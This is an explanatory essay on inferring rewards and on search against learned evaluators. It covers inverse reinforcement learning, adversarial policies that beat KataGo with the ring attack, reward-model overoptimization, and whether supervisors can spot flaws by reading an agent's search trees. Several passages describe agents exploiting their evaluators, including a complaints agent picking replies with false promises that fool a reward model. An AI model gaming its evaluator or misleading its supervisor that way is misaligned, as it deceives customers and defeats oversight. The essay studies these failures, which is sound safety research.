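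Oh, in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives their condition for the case where reward depends only on the current state. Let $\pi(s)$ be the action the person takes in state $s$, and $V^{\pi}(s')$ the long-run reward they can expect from the next state $s'$ if they carry on the same way. Their behavior is optimal if, for every state $s$ and every other action $a$,

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, V^{\pi}(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V^{\pi}(s')$$

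So in every state, the person's action must lead to next states that are, on average, at least as good as those any other action would lead to. Many reward functions satisfy this. A reward of zero everywhere makes all actions equally good, so it is consistent with anything a person might do. Ng and Russell suggested choosing a reward function that makes the observed behavior beat the alternatives by as much as possible. This gives a definite answer, but it doesn't show that the person has that reward function.

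Even with the useless answers removed, very different rewards can lead to the same behavior. Take any function $\Phi$, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state and zero to any terminal state. Let $\gamma$ be the discount, a number below 1 that says how much a reward counts if it arrives one step later. Now change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

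Over a path that starts in $s_0$ and ends after $T$ steps in the terminal state $s_T$, the added terms come to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Each intermediate state's potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The remainder depends only on the starting state, so every plan's total changes by the same amount and the best plan stays the best.

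Suppose a clerk can settle a complaint with a refund or an apology, each followed by one more step that closes the case. The discount factor is 0.9, and the potentials are 5 for the open complaint, 0 after a refund and 20 after an apology.

| Plan | Original rewards, by step | Total | Changed rewards, by step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 0, then 10 | 9 | −5, then 10 | 4 |
| Apology | 0, then 8 | 7.2 | 13, then −12 | 2.2 |

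The refund is better by 1.8 both times. But someone reading the changed rewards one step at a time would see the apology earn 13 points and the refund lose 5, and would probably conclude that the clerk should apologise.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that adding a potential term in this way never changes the best behavior, and neither does multiplying all rewards by a positive number. Any other kind of change can alter the best behavior in some environment. An agent that learned rewards changed in either of the first two ways would do exactly what the clerk does, so this ambiguity is mostly a problem for someone trying to read the rewards.

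### Situations nobody visits

The more dangerous ambiguity concerns situations that never came up. Suppose the clerk always gives a refund, and two reward functions both explain why.

| Possible action | Reward function A | Reward function B |
|---|---|---|
| Give a refund (the clerk always does this) | 10 | 10 |
| Refer the customer to a manager | 5 | 5 |
| Delete the complaint | −100 | 8 |

A million examples of the clerk's work would fit reward functions A and B equally well. If the refund budget runs out, an agent with A refers the customer to a manager, and an agent with B deletes the complaint. The clerk's behavior does rule out a reward above 10 for deleting a complaint, since a sensible clerk would then have deleted complaints all along.

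*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much ambiguity about the reward function remains with different kinds of data, assuming an unlimited supply of each.

| Data | What stays unknown |
|---|---|
| Optimal behavior | any change that keeps the same actions best, and almost everything about unvisited states |
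| Behavior with random mistakes | potential terms, how a reward is split among an action's possible results, and unreachable situations |
| Noisy comparisons of complete histories | potential terms that are equal at every starting state, and unreachable situations |
| Noisy comparisons of any two pieces of history | only the rewards for things that can't happen |

Mistakes help because their frequency indicates how much better one option is than another. In the model that Skalse and colleagues use, people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, according to a fixed formula. If a clerk chooses a refund 73% of the time and a referral 27% of the time, the formula implies that the refund is better by 1 unit. If the clerk always chose the refund, we could infer that it was better, but not by how much.

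The last row is encouraging for reward models, which usually learn from people's comparisons. But the result assumes that people compare even tiny pieces of history and that their mistakes follow the formula exactly. A grader who is regularly fooled by a confident tone makes mistakes that don't fit the formula. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real data are limited and that such assumptions rarely hold perfectly.

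They also prove that a learned reward can fail when the agent moves to a new environment. Suppose a clerk's refunds please half of customers. One reward function gives 10 for any refund, and another gives 20 if the customer is pleased and 0 if not. Both average 10, so the clerk would behave the same under either. In a branch where refunds arrive late and please only one customer in ten, the first still averages 10 but the second averages 2. If a phone call is worth 6 under both, the refund is still the better action under the first function, but the call is better under the second. The learned reward can be almost anything where the new environment behaves differently.

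The same ambiguity affects a supervisor who tries to infer an agent's values from its behavior. This is one reason researchers also look inside networks, as in audits of models in which developers have planted an objective.

### Watching people in more than one situation

The gap narrows if the observer can see the same person in different circumstances. In the refund example, the potential terms cancelled because the clerk's discount matched the one in the formula. Suppose a second clerk wants the same things but is less patient, with a discount of 0.5. Under the original rewards, the refund is worth 5 to this clerk and the apology 4. Under the changed rewards, the refund is worth 0 and the apology 7, so the second clerk's choice shows which set of rewards is right.

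Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved a general version of this result. If two people have the same reward function but discount future rewards differently or act in environments that work differently, their behavior usually determines the reward up to an added constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact condition for when the two cases differ enough. The proofs assume that people's choices include randomness of a known form.

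In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016), the observer designs the environments. The number needed then grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, so an observer who chooses well doesn't need many. For the clerk, one good test would be to take away the refund budget and watch. An experimenter can do that in an office, but some of the situations that matter most for a powerful agent are ones nobody would want to create as a test.

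Recent work mostly makes these limits more precise. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends them to environments with continuous states and actions. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) adds a normalization that selects one reward function from all those that fit the observed behavior. This makes estimation possible, but the choice is a convention, and observation can't show that it is correct.

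*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) pursues a more modest goal than recovering the true reward in situations with several agents. The learned reward only has to make the other agents respond about as they would to the true one. Even this can be impossible if the observer sees the agents behave in only one way.

### When people make systematic mistakes

All these results assume that the observer knows how people turn their goals into actions, whether perfectly or with a known kind of randomness. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, the process that turns the reward function into behavior, including its biases.

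The first theorem in "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" is that any reward function fits any behavior, given a suitable planner. Someone who loses a chess game may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and play well. Watching more games doesn't help, because reversing both the goal and the planner leaves every move the same.

Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Three absurd explanations turn out to be about as short as any explanation can be:

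- The person has no preferences, and the planner produces this behavior regardless.
- The person gets a reward for each action they take, whatever it is, and chooses it for that reason.
- The person gets a penalty for each action they take, and always chooses the worst option.

A sensible account of human goals and biases takes longer to write down. Reversing both the planner and the reward function in that account barely lengthens it, so an observer can't use simplicity to tell whether people want something or its opposite.

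The result depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible account is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore claim it only for "reasonable" languages, a term with no agreed definition. The argument still seems strong, because such an invented language would already contain the answer.

The choice of explanation affects what an agent does next. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, if any reward function is possible, then whatever an agent does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

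Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to add some normative assumptions, which are claims about what people value or when they are being irrational that can't be learned from observation alone. A tablebase can identify a blunder because the rules define winning. To identify a clerk's blunder, an observer must already know something about what the clerk was trying to achieve. People seem to manage this with one another. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about who is behaving irrationally, which suggests that they share many of the assumptions a machine would need.

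## Does more search correct a wrong evaluation or exploit it?

Chess programs usually score a position more accurately when they search longer, but Leela missed a forced checkmate in one puzzle after examining 60 million positions. Extra search helps when it adds information that the value network lacks. In a board game, this information comes from finished games, and an open-world agent may have nothing equivalent.

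### Why search can repair a bad value network

The value network scores an unfinished position only once, when the program adds it to the search tree, but every simulation that reaches a finished game adds the true result to the averages.

The network therefore matters less and less as the search goes on. Let $N$ be the number of visits to a move, $m$ the number of unfinished positions the search has added beneath it, and $\bar\delta$ the network's average error on those positions. The network's errors shift the move's average score by

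$$\frac{m}{N}\,\bar\delta$$

If there are 50 unfinished positions beneath the move and the network overrates each by 0.5, these errors raise the move's average value by 0.25 after 100 visits, 0.025 after 1,000 and 0.0025 after 10,000.

The remaining visits end in true results, but some of those results come from bad moves. The selection rule gradually reduces the share of visits that bad moves get. Under AlphaZero's rule, a move whose average score is lower than the best move's by $g$ gets roughly $c_{\text{puct}}\,P\sqrt{n}/g$ of the $n$ visits. With a constant $c_{\text{puct}}$ of 2, a probability $P$ of 0.5 and a gap $g$ of 0.2, that is about 5% of 10,000 visits, but only 0.5% of a million. The average therefore moves towards the result of best play. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári proved in 2006 that the probability of a closely related search, UCT, picking the wrong move falls to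 zero as the number of simulations grows.

The proof doesn't establish how long this takes. A mid-game Go position has far more continuations than any computer can visit, so nearly all the scores in the tree still come from the network. Even in a chess position with four pieces, Leela needed about 12,000 simulations to overcome one wrong score.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, and the writer Gwern Branwen disagreed about what this means for an agent's goals. Turner claims that trained agents don't optimize reward. He argues that reward changes the network during training, and the finished agent pursues whatever goals those changes produced. Branwen objected that AlphaZero is a counterexample. With enough simulations, its search tree becomes the complete game tree, where every branch ends in a true game result, and the network only saves time by storing earlier answers. Branwen also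 noted that programs like this give up pieces or territory to make a win safer when they are ahead, and take big risks when they are behind. A program that had learned to value captured pieces for their own sake wouldn't do this.

Turner replied that AlphaZero mostly searches over a learned evaluator's estimates, which may track something that only correlated with winning during training. He would accept Branwen's description if most of the program's strength came from searching over the reward itself.

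Branwen and Turner seem to be describing different amounts of search. In a simple endgame, the search reaches finished games almost at once, so Branwen is right. For a single opening move with 800 simulations, Turner's description is closer. Training also keeps correcting the network, because each self-play game ends in a true result. But both kinds of correction need a rule that recognizes a finished game and scores it.

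### MuZero, which plans with rules it has learned

MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, trains on true results, but its search has no access to them because it uses the predictions of neural networks in place of the rules. One network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers called a hidden state. Another predicts the next hidden state after a given move, and a third proposes moves and estimates a value.

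In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) tested how accurate MuZero's predictions are. They trained MuZero on two board games, 9×9 Go and Gomoku (five in a row), and on the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. They also trained a decoder, a network that turns a hidden state back into a picture of the board or screen, so that they could compare what MuZero predicted several moves ahead with what actually happened.

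In the board games, the decoded pictures were accurate for a few moves and blurry after 20. The Atari predictions were worse, especially for small moving objects such as balls and ghosts. One likely reason is that MuZero was trained to predict only five steps ahead. Predictions were also worse for situations from early in training, which the final network no longer saw.

MuZero's search also continued past the end of the game. In one Gomoku tree, Black had already won, but the search reached a later position where White also completed five in a row. The value estimate still favored Black, and such estimates generally stayed accurate for about ten moves beyond the end. MuZero had therefore learned something close to the rule that a finished game stays finished, though nothing in its search enforced it.

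MuZero plays well in spite of these errors, and Guei and colleagues trace this to averaging. If $\mu$ is a move's true value and $\delta_i$ is the error in the $i$-th estimate, the average after $n$ visits is

$$\bar X = \mu + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i$$

Averaging mostly cancels errors that go in both directions, as in AlphaZero's search, but if every estimate is 0.1 too high, the average is too, however many estimates there are. In Go, averaging the estimates along 15 or 30 moves gave a much smaller error than using a single estimate. In Pong, averaging made no real difference because the errors all tended to go in the same direction, although they stayed within a limited range.

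More search kept improving play in Go and Gomoku but didn't change Pong scores, because the agent already played Pong almost perfectly. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations. Guei and colleagues suggest that errors built up over longer predictions, but they didn't test this directly. Their networks were also much smaller than the original MuZero's. Still, the results are a warning for designs like LeCun's, in which an agent plans with a learned world model in environments much more complicated than Ms. Pacman's.

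### Opponents that search for the evaluator's mistakes

Search can miss a mistake even when it has the exact rules. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo follows AlphaZero's design, and its search is measured in visits per move, which are roughly the same as simulations.

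The attacking program, or adversary, learned by playing against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as it began to win. It could run any position through KataGo's network but couldn't see the network's parameters. When its search reached a position where KataGo was to move, it sampled a move from KataGo's policy network instead of assuming that KataGo would play as the adversary would.

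The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with only 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won by claiming one corner of the board and leaving stray stones in the large area that KataGo controlled. Human players would have agreed that KataGo had won, but under the Tromp–Taylor rules KataGo got no points for empty territory that also touched the adversary's stones. KataGo could have captured those stones but passed, and the adversary passed too, which ended the game with the adversary ahead.

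KataGo lost under rules that it had trained on and that Wang and colleagues had set for the match. They had switched off its optional features for human-style play, so it was not just following human conventions, as some people suspected. Even a little search could reveal that passing loses, because two passes end the game and the search then reaches the real result. This is probably why the attack worked only when KataGo used very little search. With KataGo at 8 visits per move, the adversary won 88% of games when it simulated KataGo's search in full, but only 15% when it sampled from KataGo's policy network instead, which takes less computation.

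Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while it still had useful moves. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version. The researchers trained another adversary against it, with about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training used, and this one found a much more serious weakness. It led KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounded and captured the ring. The table gives its results against the original KataGo, without the passing restriction.

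| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. More search helped it against the adversary, but the adversary still won 36 of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits, which take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

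Amateurs could beat the adversary, but it beat KataGo because KataGo misjudged the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. This is likely because the capture was too far ahead for most branches to reach, so the search relied on the network's estimates, and averaging them couldn't remove a mistake repeated in branch after branch.

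The weakness wasn't confined to one program. One member of the team, an expert Go player, learned the method from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would normally be hopeless against an opponent of that strength.

### Defenses against the ring attack

KataGo's developers responded to the ring attack in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the attack was under way. The original adversary won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version using 32 visits per move. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same network using 4,096 visits per move.

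Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses. The first was KataGo's method of training on examples of the attack. The second was nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a new attack and the defender trained against it. The third was a new Go program built around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, to see whether the older type caused the vulnerability.

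They then trained new adversaries against each defense. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research organization that did the work.

| Defender | Defender's visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
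| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All these adversaries used some version of the ring. A different adversary got the December 2023 version to give away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games against it at 512 visits. The researchers found that defending against any particular attack took little computation, but a new attack often took much less than the defender's training. The adversary that won 42% of games after the nine rounds had used 26% as much computation as the defender's training.

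The defenses did make attacks harder. Another adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round defender at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think training against a much larger and more varied set of attacks might eventually produce a secure program. They suspect that self-play contributes to the weakness, since a program that plays only copies of itself has little reason to explore positions that both players misjudge.

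### What happens when every plan gets its score from the same evaluator

An agent can choose an overrated plan even if nobody is trying to fool its evaluator. If the complaints agent drafts $n$ equally good replies and a reward model scores each with a small random error, the agent sends the reply with the highest score, which probably has a large positive error.

Let the errors $\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_n$ be independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The winner's expected error is then the expected maximum of $n$ such numbers. For any positive $t$,

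$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[\max_i \varepsilon_i]} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[e^{t\max_i \varepsilon_i}\big] \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{t\varepsilon_i}\big] \;=\; n\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$$

The first step uses the fact that the exponential function curves upward, and the second replaces the largest of $n$ positive terms with their sum. Taking logarithms and choosing the best $t$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \varepsilon_i\big] \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$$

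The exact values are somewhat lower than this limit. The top-scoring of 10 plans is overrated by about 1.5 standard deviations, the top of 100 by about 2.5, and the top of 1,000 by about 3.2. If every reply is really worth 0.60 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 10 will typically score 0.68 and the best of 1,000 will score 0.76. The supervisor would see a higher score after a longer search even though the replies hadn't improved.

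Real plans differ in quality, so search also finds better ones. The next table assumes that the plans' true worth and the errors are both normally distributed with the same standard deviation, so half of the winning plan's advantage is real.

| Plans compared | Overrating if all plans are equally good | Real gain if plans vary as much as errors | Overrating in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
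| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

With errors like these, more search still finds better plans on average, but the scores exaggerate the improvement. A supervisor who knew how many plans the agent compared could correct for the exaggeration by lowering the winning plan's score.

The outlook is worse if the evaluation is very wrong about a few plans. Suppose one reply in a thousand contains a false promise, and the reward model scores every such reply above every honest one. An agent that compares 10 replies has about a 1% chance of choosing one with a false promise. The chance is about 10% with 100 replies and 63% with 1,000, and it is almost certain with 10,000. A short search would look safe in testing, but a longer one using the same reward model would almost always select a reply that lies to the customer.

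A game program's search can also favor a move because of an evaluation error, but further simulations may reach the end of a game and lower the move's score. The complaints agent's search tree has no such endings. If the agent looks several letters ahead, the reward model scores the later letters too, and a reward model that overrates false promises will probably overrate the letters that follow from them.

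### Measurements on reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of increasingly optimizing a language model's answers against a reward model. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been very expensive, so the researchers used one reward model, called the gold standard, in place of human judges. They trained proxy reward models on its judgments, then optimized answers against a proxy while tracking the gold-standard score.

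The researchers optimized against the proxy in two ways. In best-of-$n$, the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the language model is trained to write answers that the proxy scores highly. Both methods improved the gold-standard score at first. With more optimization, the proxy's score kept rising while the gold-standard score levelled off and then fell, which the researchers called overoptimization.

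Their formulas use the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far a new set of probabilities has moved from an original one. If $d$ is the square root of the divergence between the optimized model and the original, the gold-standard improvement under reinforcement learning follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy's size and how much data trained it. The improvement peaks at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where it equals $\beta d^*$. If the formula continues to hold, the improvement falls back to zero at $e d^*$, about 2.7 times that distance, and beyond that the optimized model is worse than the one the developers started with.

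Overoptimization also occurs in some newer methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences between pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the same formula fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold standard. Their correction for the tendency to favor longer answers didn't prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

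By 2025, researchers had proposed several remedies, such as combining the scores of many reward models or lowering scores that are uncertain. These reduce the damage but don't remove it. The most common precaution is to limit how much training can change the language model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how generous that limit should be. In their model, the rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation $\sigma$. The designer has $M$ comparisons between pairs of answers, and a KL divergence of at most $K$ to spend. On average, a fraction $p$ of all answers is suitable for any given question. The expected improvement $\Delta$ then can't exceed

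$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The part involving $M$ follows from the same reasoning as the overrating formula. With $M$ comparisons, the designer has information about at most $2M$ answers. As far as anyone can tell, every other answer is worth the average. So the agent can expect at most the highest reward among the answers in the data that suit the question. Searching further can't help, because the data don't distinguish the remaining answers from one another.

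Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold-standard model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then let each choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. The best gold-standard improvement grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of $M$, as predicted. For the smallest proxy, this relationship explained 99.2% of the variation, while a straight line in $M$ explained 57.1%. The results were similar, with a slightly looser fit, when random errors changed about a third of the labels.

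By this rule, 500 times as much data raises the limit by only about 40%. So a developer who gives an agent far more computing power to search, without much more information about what people want, shouldn't expect much improvement. The experiments covered single answers to chat questions, and the judge was another AI model, so they don't show how quickly a planner would run into the same limit. The theory also proves that a designer who picks the comparisons well can make the improvement grow at the same rate as the limit. It doesn't predict the fall in the gold-standard score that researchers found in experiments.

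A limit on divergence reduces the risk of choosing answers that only look good, but it also rules out good answers that are very unusual. For AlphaGo, a rule against straying far from human play might have excluded move 37. Go programs can stray more safely because the result of the game eventually shows whether an unusual move was good.

### Turner's argument against searching for highly rated plans

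Turner goes further and argues that designers shouldn't build agents that aim to find highly rated plans. He considers designs in which an actor proposes plans and a grader evaluates them. If the designers want diamonds, they might train the grader to predict how many diamonds a plan will produce, and the actor to find the plans with the highest grades. Such an actor aims for high grades rather than diamonds, so a plan that makes the grader wrongly predict a huge number serves its aim just as well as one that produces that many. Its search for the highest grade is therefore in effect a search for such mistakes.

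This differs from Byrnes's two gaps because the actor in Turner's example has learned exactly what its designers intended, and the problem is in what they intended. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that can withstand an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident of this even if the grader is reasonably smarter than the actor. The actor doesn't have to tamper with any equipment. If the grade were Albert Einstein's opinion after thinking about a plan for a while, the actor would look for a plan that misled Einstein.

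Turner's alternative is an agent that cares about the thing itself. He imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. If she makes him care about doing what she would judge to be hard work, he has a reason to deceive her. She could instead make him care about working hard. He would still plan and compare his options. When his friends start talking about a video game before class, he predicts that he will daydream about it during math, so he walks away. He uses his judgment to find a way to work hard, but he isn't trying to get a high rating from it.

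One reader replied that an agent sometimes has to optimize against a learned evaluator. If it has no existing behavior to copy and can't practice millions of times, it has to plan with its world model, and it has no true reward to plan for. The reader thought that exploiting an evaluator is much like overfitting, where a model fits accidents in its data, and that similar remedies should work. An agent that tracked its uncertainty about the reward could avoid plans whose high scores were poorly supported. Turner answered that he wasn't arguing against planning with a world model.

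The results on reward models partly support both of them. Limits on optimization work, as the reader hoped, and moderate optimization against an imperfect grader produced real improvements. But these limits work by stopping the search early. Turner objects to designs that are safe only while something holds them back, because one part of the system is then searching for weaknesses in another. He compares this to building a toaster with a small refrigerator inside to cool the toast.

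Another reply is that a sensible agent wouldn't want to fool its own evaluator. Someone who wants a million dollars doesn't usually look for ways to convince themselves that they already have it. This is close to Turner's view of people, but it assumes that the agent wants the money rather than the feeling of having it. Turner's boy could also make mistakes about what counts as hard work. If he compared a thousand plans for the day, the one he rated highest would probably be overrated, for the same statistical reason as before. Turner accepts that such an agent can be fooled, but says the difference is that it isn't looking for ways to be fooled.

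That difference may be important for a very capable agent, but Turner's description of the boy's mind is speculative, as he says. It doesn't give engineers a tested way to train one kind of agent and not the other. The two boys would often behave the same way during ordinary work.

The problem is also more serious when an agent has more possible actions. Turner expects it to be fairly mild if the agent can choose only among a few, and he has no objection to searching a short list of plans that people have already approved. But he thinks even three paragraphs of free English text give an agent enough room to find seriously misleading plans. A complaints agent that chooses between a refund, an apology and referral to a manager is therefore safer than one that writes its own letters.

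## What can a person learn by reading the search?

The supervisor of the complaints agent could still stop a misleading letter if she noticed the problem in the search tree. Few researchers have tested whether people can find mistakes this way. In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (2021), Lam, Lin and colleagues found no earlier study that used search trees in a principled way to explain an agent's decisions, so they built a game and an agent for the purpose.

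The game Tug of War has two lanes, and each player has a base at one end of each lane. Every 30 seconds, each player chooses a lane and buys buildings there. The buildings produce three types of soldiers, which march and fight on their own. Each type beats one of the others, as in rock-paper-scissors. The first player to destroy an enemy base wins. If all the bases survive 40 rounds, the player with the most damaged base loses.

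The agent resembles AlphaZero but also had to learn the rules. One network predicts the next state. Another estimates the chance of winning after each possible purchase, and the agent uses these estimates to rank purchases and to score the states at the end of its search. The agent considers 20 of its own purchases against 10 replies, then 5 against 3 in the following round, which makes about 3,000 futures per decision. It then chooses a purchase by minimax. After two days of training, it seemed to play better than most people with some experience of the game.

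The researchers made the search tree easy to read. Each predicted state lists the health of the bases, the buildings, and the soldiers in each part of the map. The agent also estimates the probability of each outcome, such as an 88.8% chance of winning by destroying the enemy's top base.

### What five developers found

Three of the system's main programmers and two of the agent's main designers spent about four hours together reading search trees from 13 games the agent had lost. They learned little from early decisions, when every purchase had about the same estimated chance of winning. Instead, they looked at trees from just before the estimate fell sharply, and at trees where it varied a lot between purchases.

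Several of the flaws they found were predictions of impossible events. A nearly destroyed base gained health from one predicted state to the next, although damage in this game is permanent. The opponent had two soldiers of a type that none of its buildings could produce. In another tree, both players bought buildings only in the top lane, but two of the predicted futures had different numbers of soldiers in the bottom lane.

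The estimates of winning had flaws too. In one line of play, the agent predicted that its own base would fall to about zero health, which should have ended the game. The search instead continued to an impossible state and gave the agent some chance of winning from there. It passed that chance back up the tree and so ranked a losing line above an arguably better one. In another tree, the agent predicted that it would win by destroying the top base in one line and the bottom base in a nearly identical line. A reader who saw only a single figure for the chance of winning might have missed this difference.

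Some of these flaws would be visible even to a reader who didn't know how to win the game.

| Flaw in the tree | What the reader has to know | Must the reader know what winning means? |
|---|---|---|
| A base regains health | Damage is permanent | No |
| Soldiers appear without a building | How players get soldiers | No |
| A lane changes though nobody acted in it | The lanes are separate | No |
| The agent may still win after losing a base | Losing a base loses the game | Yes |
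| Similar futures get very different forecasts | Small changes should rarely matter so much | Only to decide which forecast is wrong |

The first three are errors in predicting what will happen, and someone who knows how a business works could spot similar errors in the complaints agent's tree. For example, a supervisor doesn't need a theory of fairness to see that the agent is wrong if it predicts that a customer will reply to a letter before receiving it.

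The developers did use the definition of winning to decide where to look, though. They chose lost games and searched them for sudden drops in the estimated chance of winning. The supervisor has no equivalent list of failures, only the complaints that went visibly wrong, and these may not include cases where a customer believed a false promise.

The study also couldn't have uncovered a wrong objective, because the agent received a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing. Every flaw was therefore a mistake about how the game worked or who would win. A reader of the complaints agent's tree might find accurate predictions of a result nobody should want.

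### Turning what readers know into rules

Reading thousands of futures by eye is slow, so after finding the base that regained health, the developers wrote a script to look for the same error in every search tree from six lost games. In four of those games, shortly before losing, the agent had expected a base to recover.

*Beyond Value* (Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a general method, adapted from a technique for testing language software. A user writes a rule describing something that should never happen, and a program highlights every place in the search trees where it does. A rule can concern a single state, such as soldiers without a building, or compare a state with the next one. It can also test symmetry, since swapping the two lanes should swap the forecasts.

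The developers tried their rules on one lost game, which contained 103,520 predicted steps. The enemy's top base gained health in 26,540 of them, about a quarter. They also found 663 states containing a soldier called an immortal but not the building that produces it. The same check for banelings, a cheaper unit that the agent bought more often, found only two such states. The developers suspected that the agent had seen too few immortals in training.

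This agent won 80% to 90% of its games against other trained agents, so a search tree can contain thousands of impossible events and still lead to good moves. This makes it hard for an overseer to know how to respond to a flaw. An overseer who stopped the agent at every impossible prediction would have stopped it constantly, and neither study measured how often a flaw changed the agent's choice of move.

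Seven graduate students who had taken a course in reinforcement learning but didn't know the game then used the method. After a 30-minute tutorial, they spent the rest of a two-hour session writing as many rules as they could, and produced 126 in total. The researchers judged that 98 were correct and that 12 described situations that were suspicious but not impossible. The other 16 were wrong because the student had misunderstood the game. About two-thirds of the 110 usable rules were original, rather than variations on examples the students had seen.

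| What the rule checks | Usable rules | Must the writer know what winning means? |
|---|---|---|
| Health, buildings and soldiers | 69 | No |
| Whether win probabilities stay in range, or match in mirrored states | 15 | No |
| Wins or losses that shouldn't be possible | 26 | Yes |

Someone who understood how the game worked, but not how to win it, could have written about three-quarters of the rules. The other quarter included some of the most useful rules. One student wrote that a player whose top base has no health left should have no chance of winning in that lane, and the researchers were surprised that the agent broke this rule.

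Wrong rules like these 16 would be a bigger problem in an office. The researchers could identify them because they had designed the game. If the supervisor of the complaints agent writes that a customer who gets a refund never complains again, the program will report false errors, and no rulebook can show that they are false. The method should work better for facts that an office can state exactly, such as the limit on a refund or the date a parcel left the warehouse.

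Both studies are small, and neither compared its readers with people who saw only the agent's moves. All the readers had training in AI, and they examined finished games at leisure rather than deciding whether to stop a move in progress. The method also works only if people can read the predicted states. Lam and colleagues exclude agents like MuZero, which search over lists of learned numbers, and LeCun's design would have the same problem.

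### Language models that search the web

Language-model agents can search over web pages, which anyone can read. In *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024) tested this on working copies of shopping sites, forums and other websites. A typical task was to find the cheapest red Toyota under $2,000.

At each page, the language model GPT-4o suggests up to five next actions, such as clicking a link or typing into a search box. The program carries them out, and GPT-4o scores the resulting pages. The program always continues from the most promising page, examines up to 20 pages, each at most five actions away, and then returns to the best one. The search raised the success rate from 15.0% to 19.2% on one set of 812 tasks, and from 18.9% to 26.4% on another set of 910 that required understanding images. These results were good for 2024, but later agents have done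 much better.

The resulting tree shows every page the agent visited, the action that led there, and a score. It is easier to read than a tree of Go positions, but it records things that have already happened. AlphaZero can examine a bad move without playing it, whereas this agent finds out what a button does by pressing it. The program can reset a copied website and try another branch, but an order placed on a real website stays placed, so a supervisor who reads the tree afterwards is too late to prevent it.

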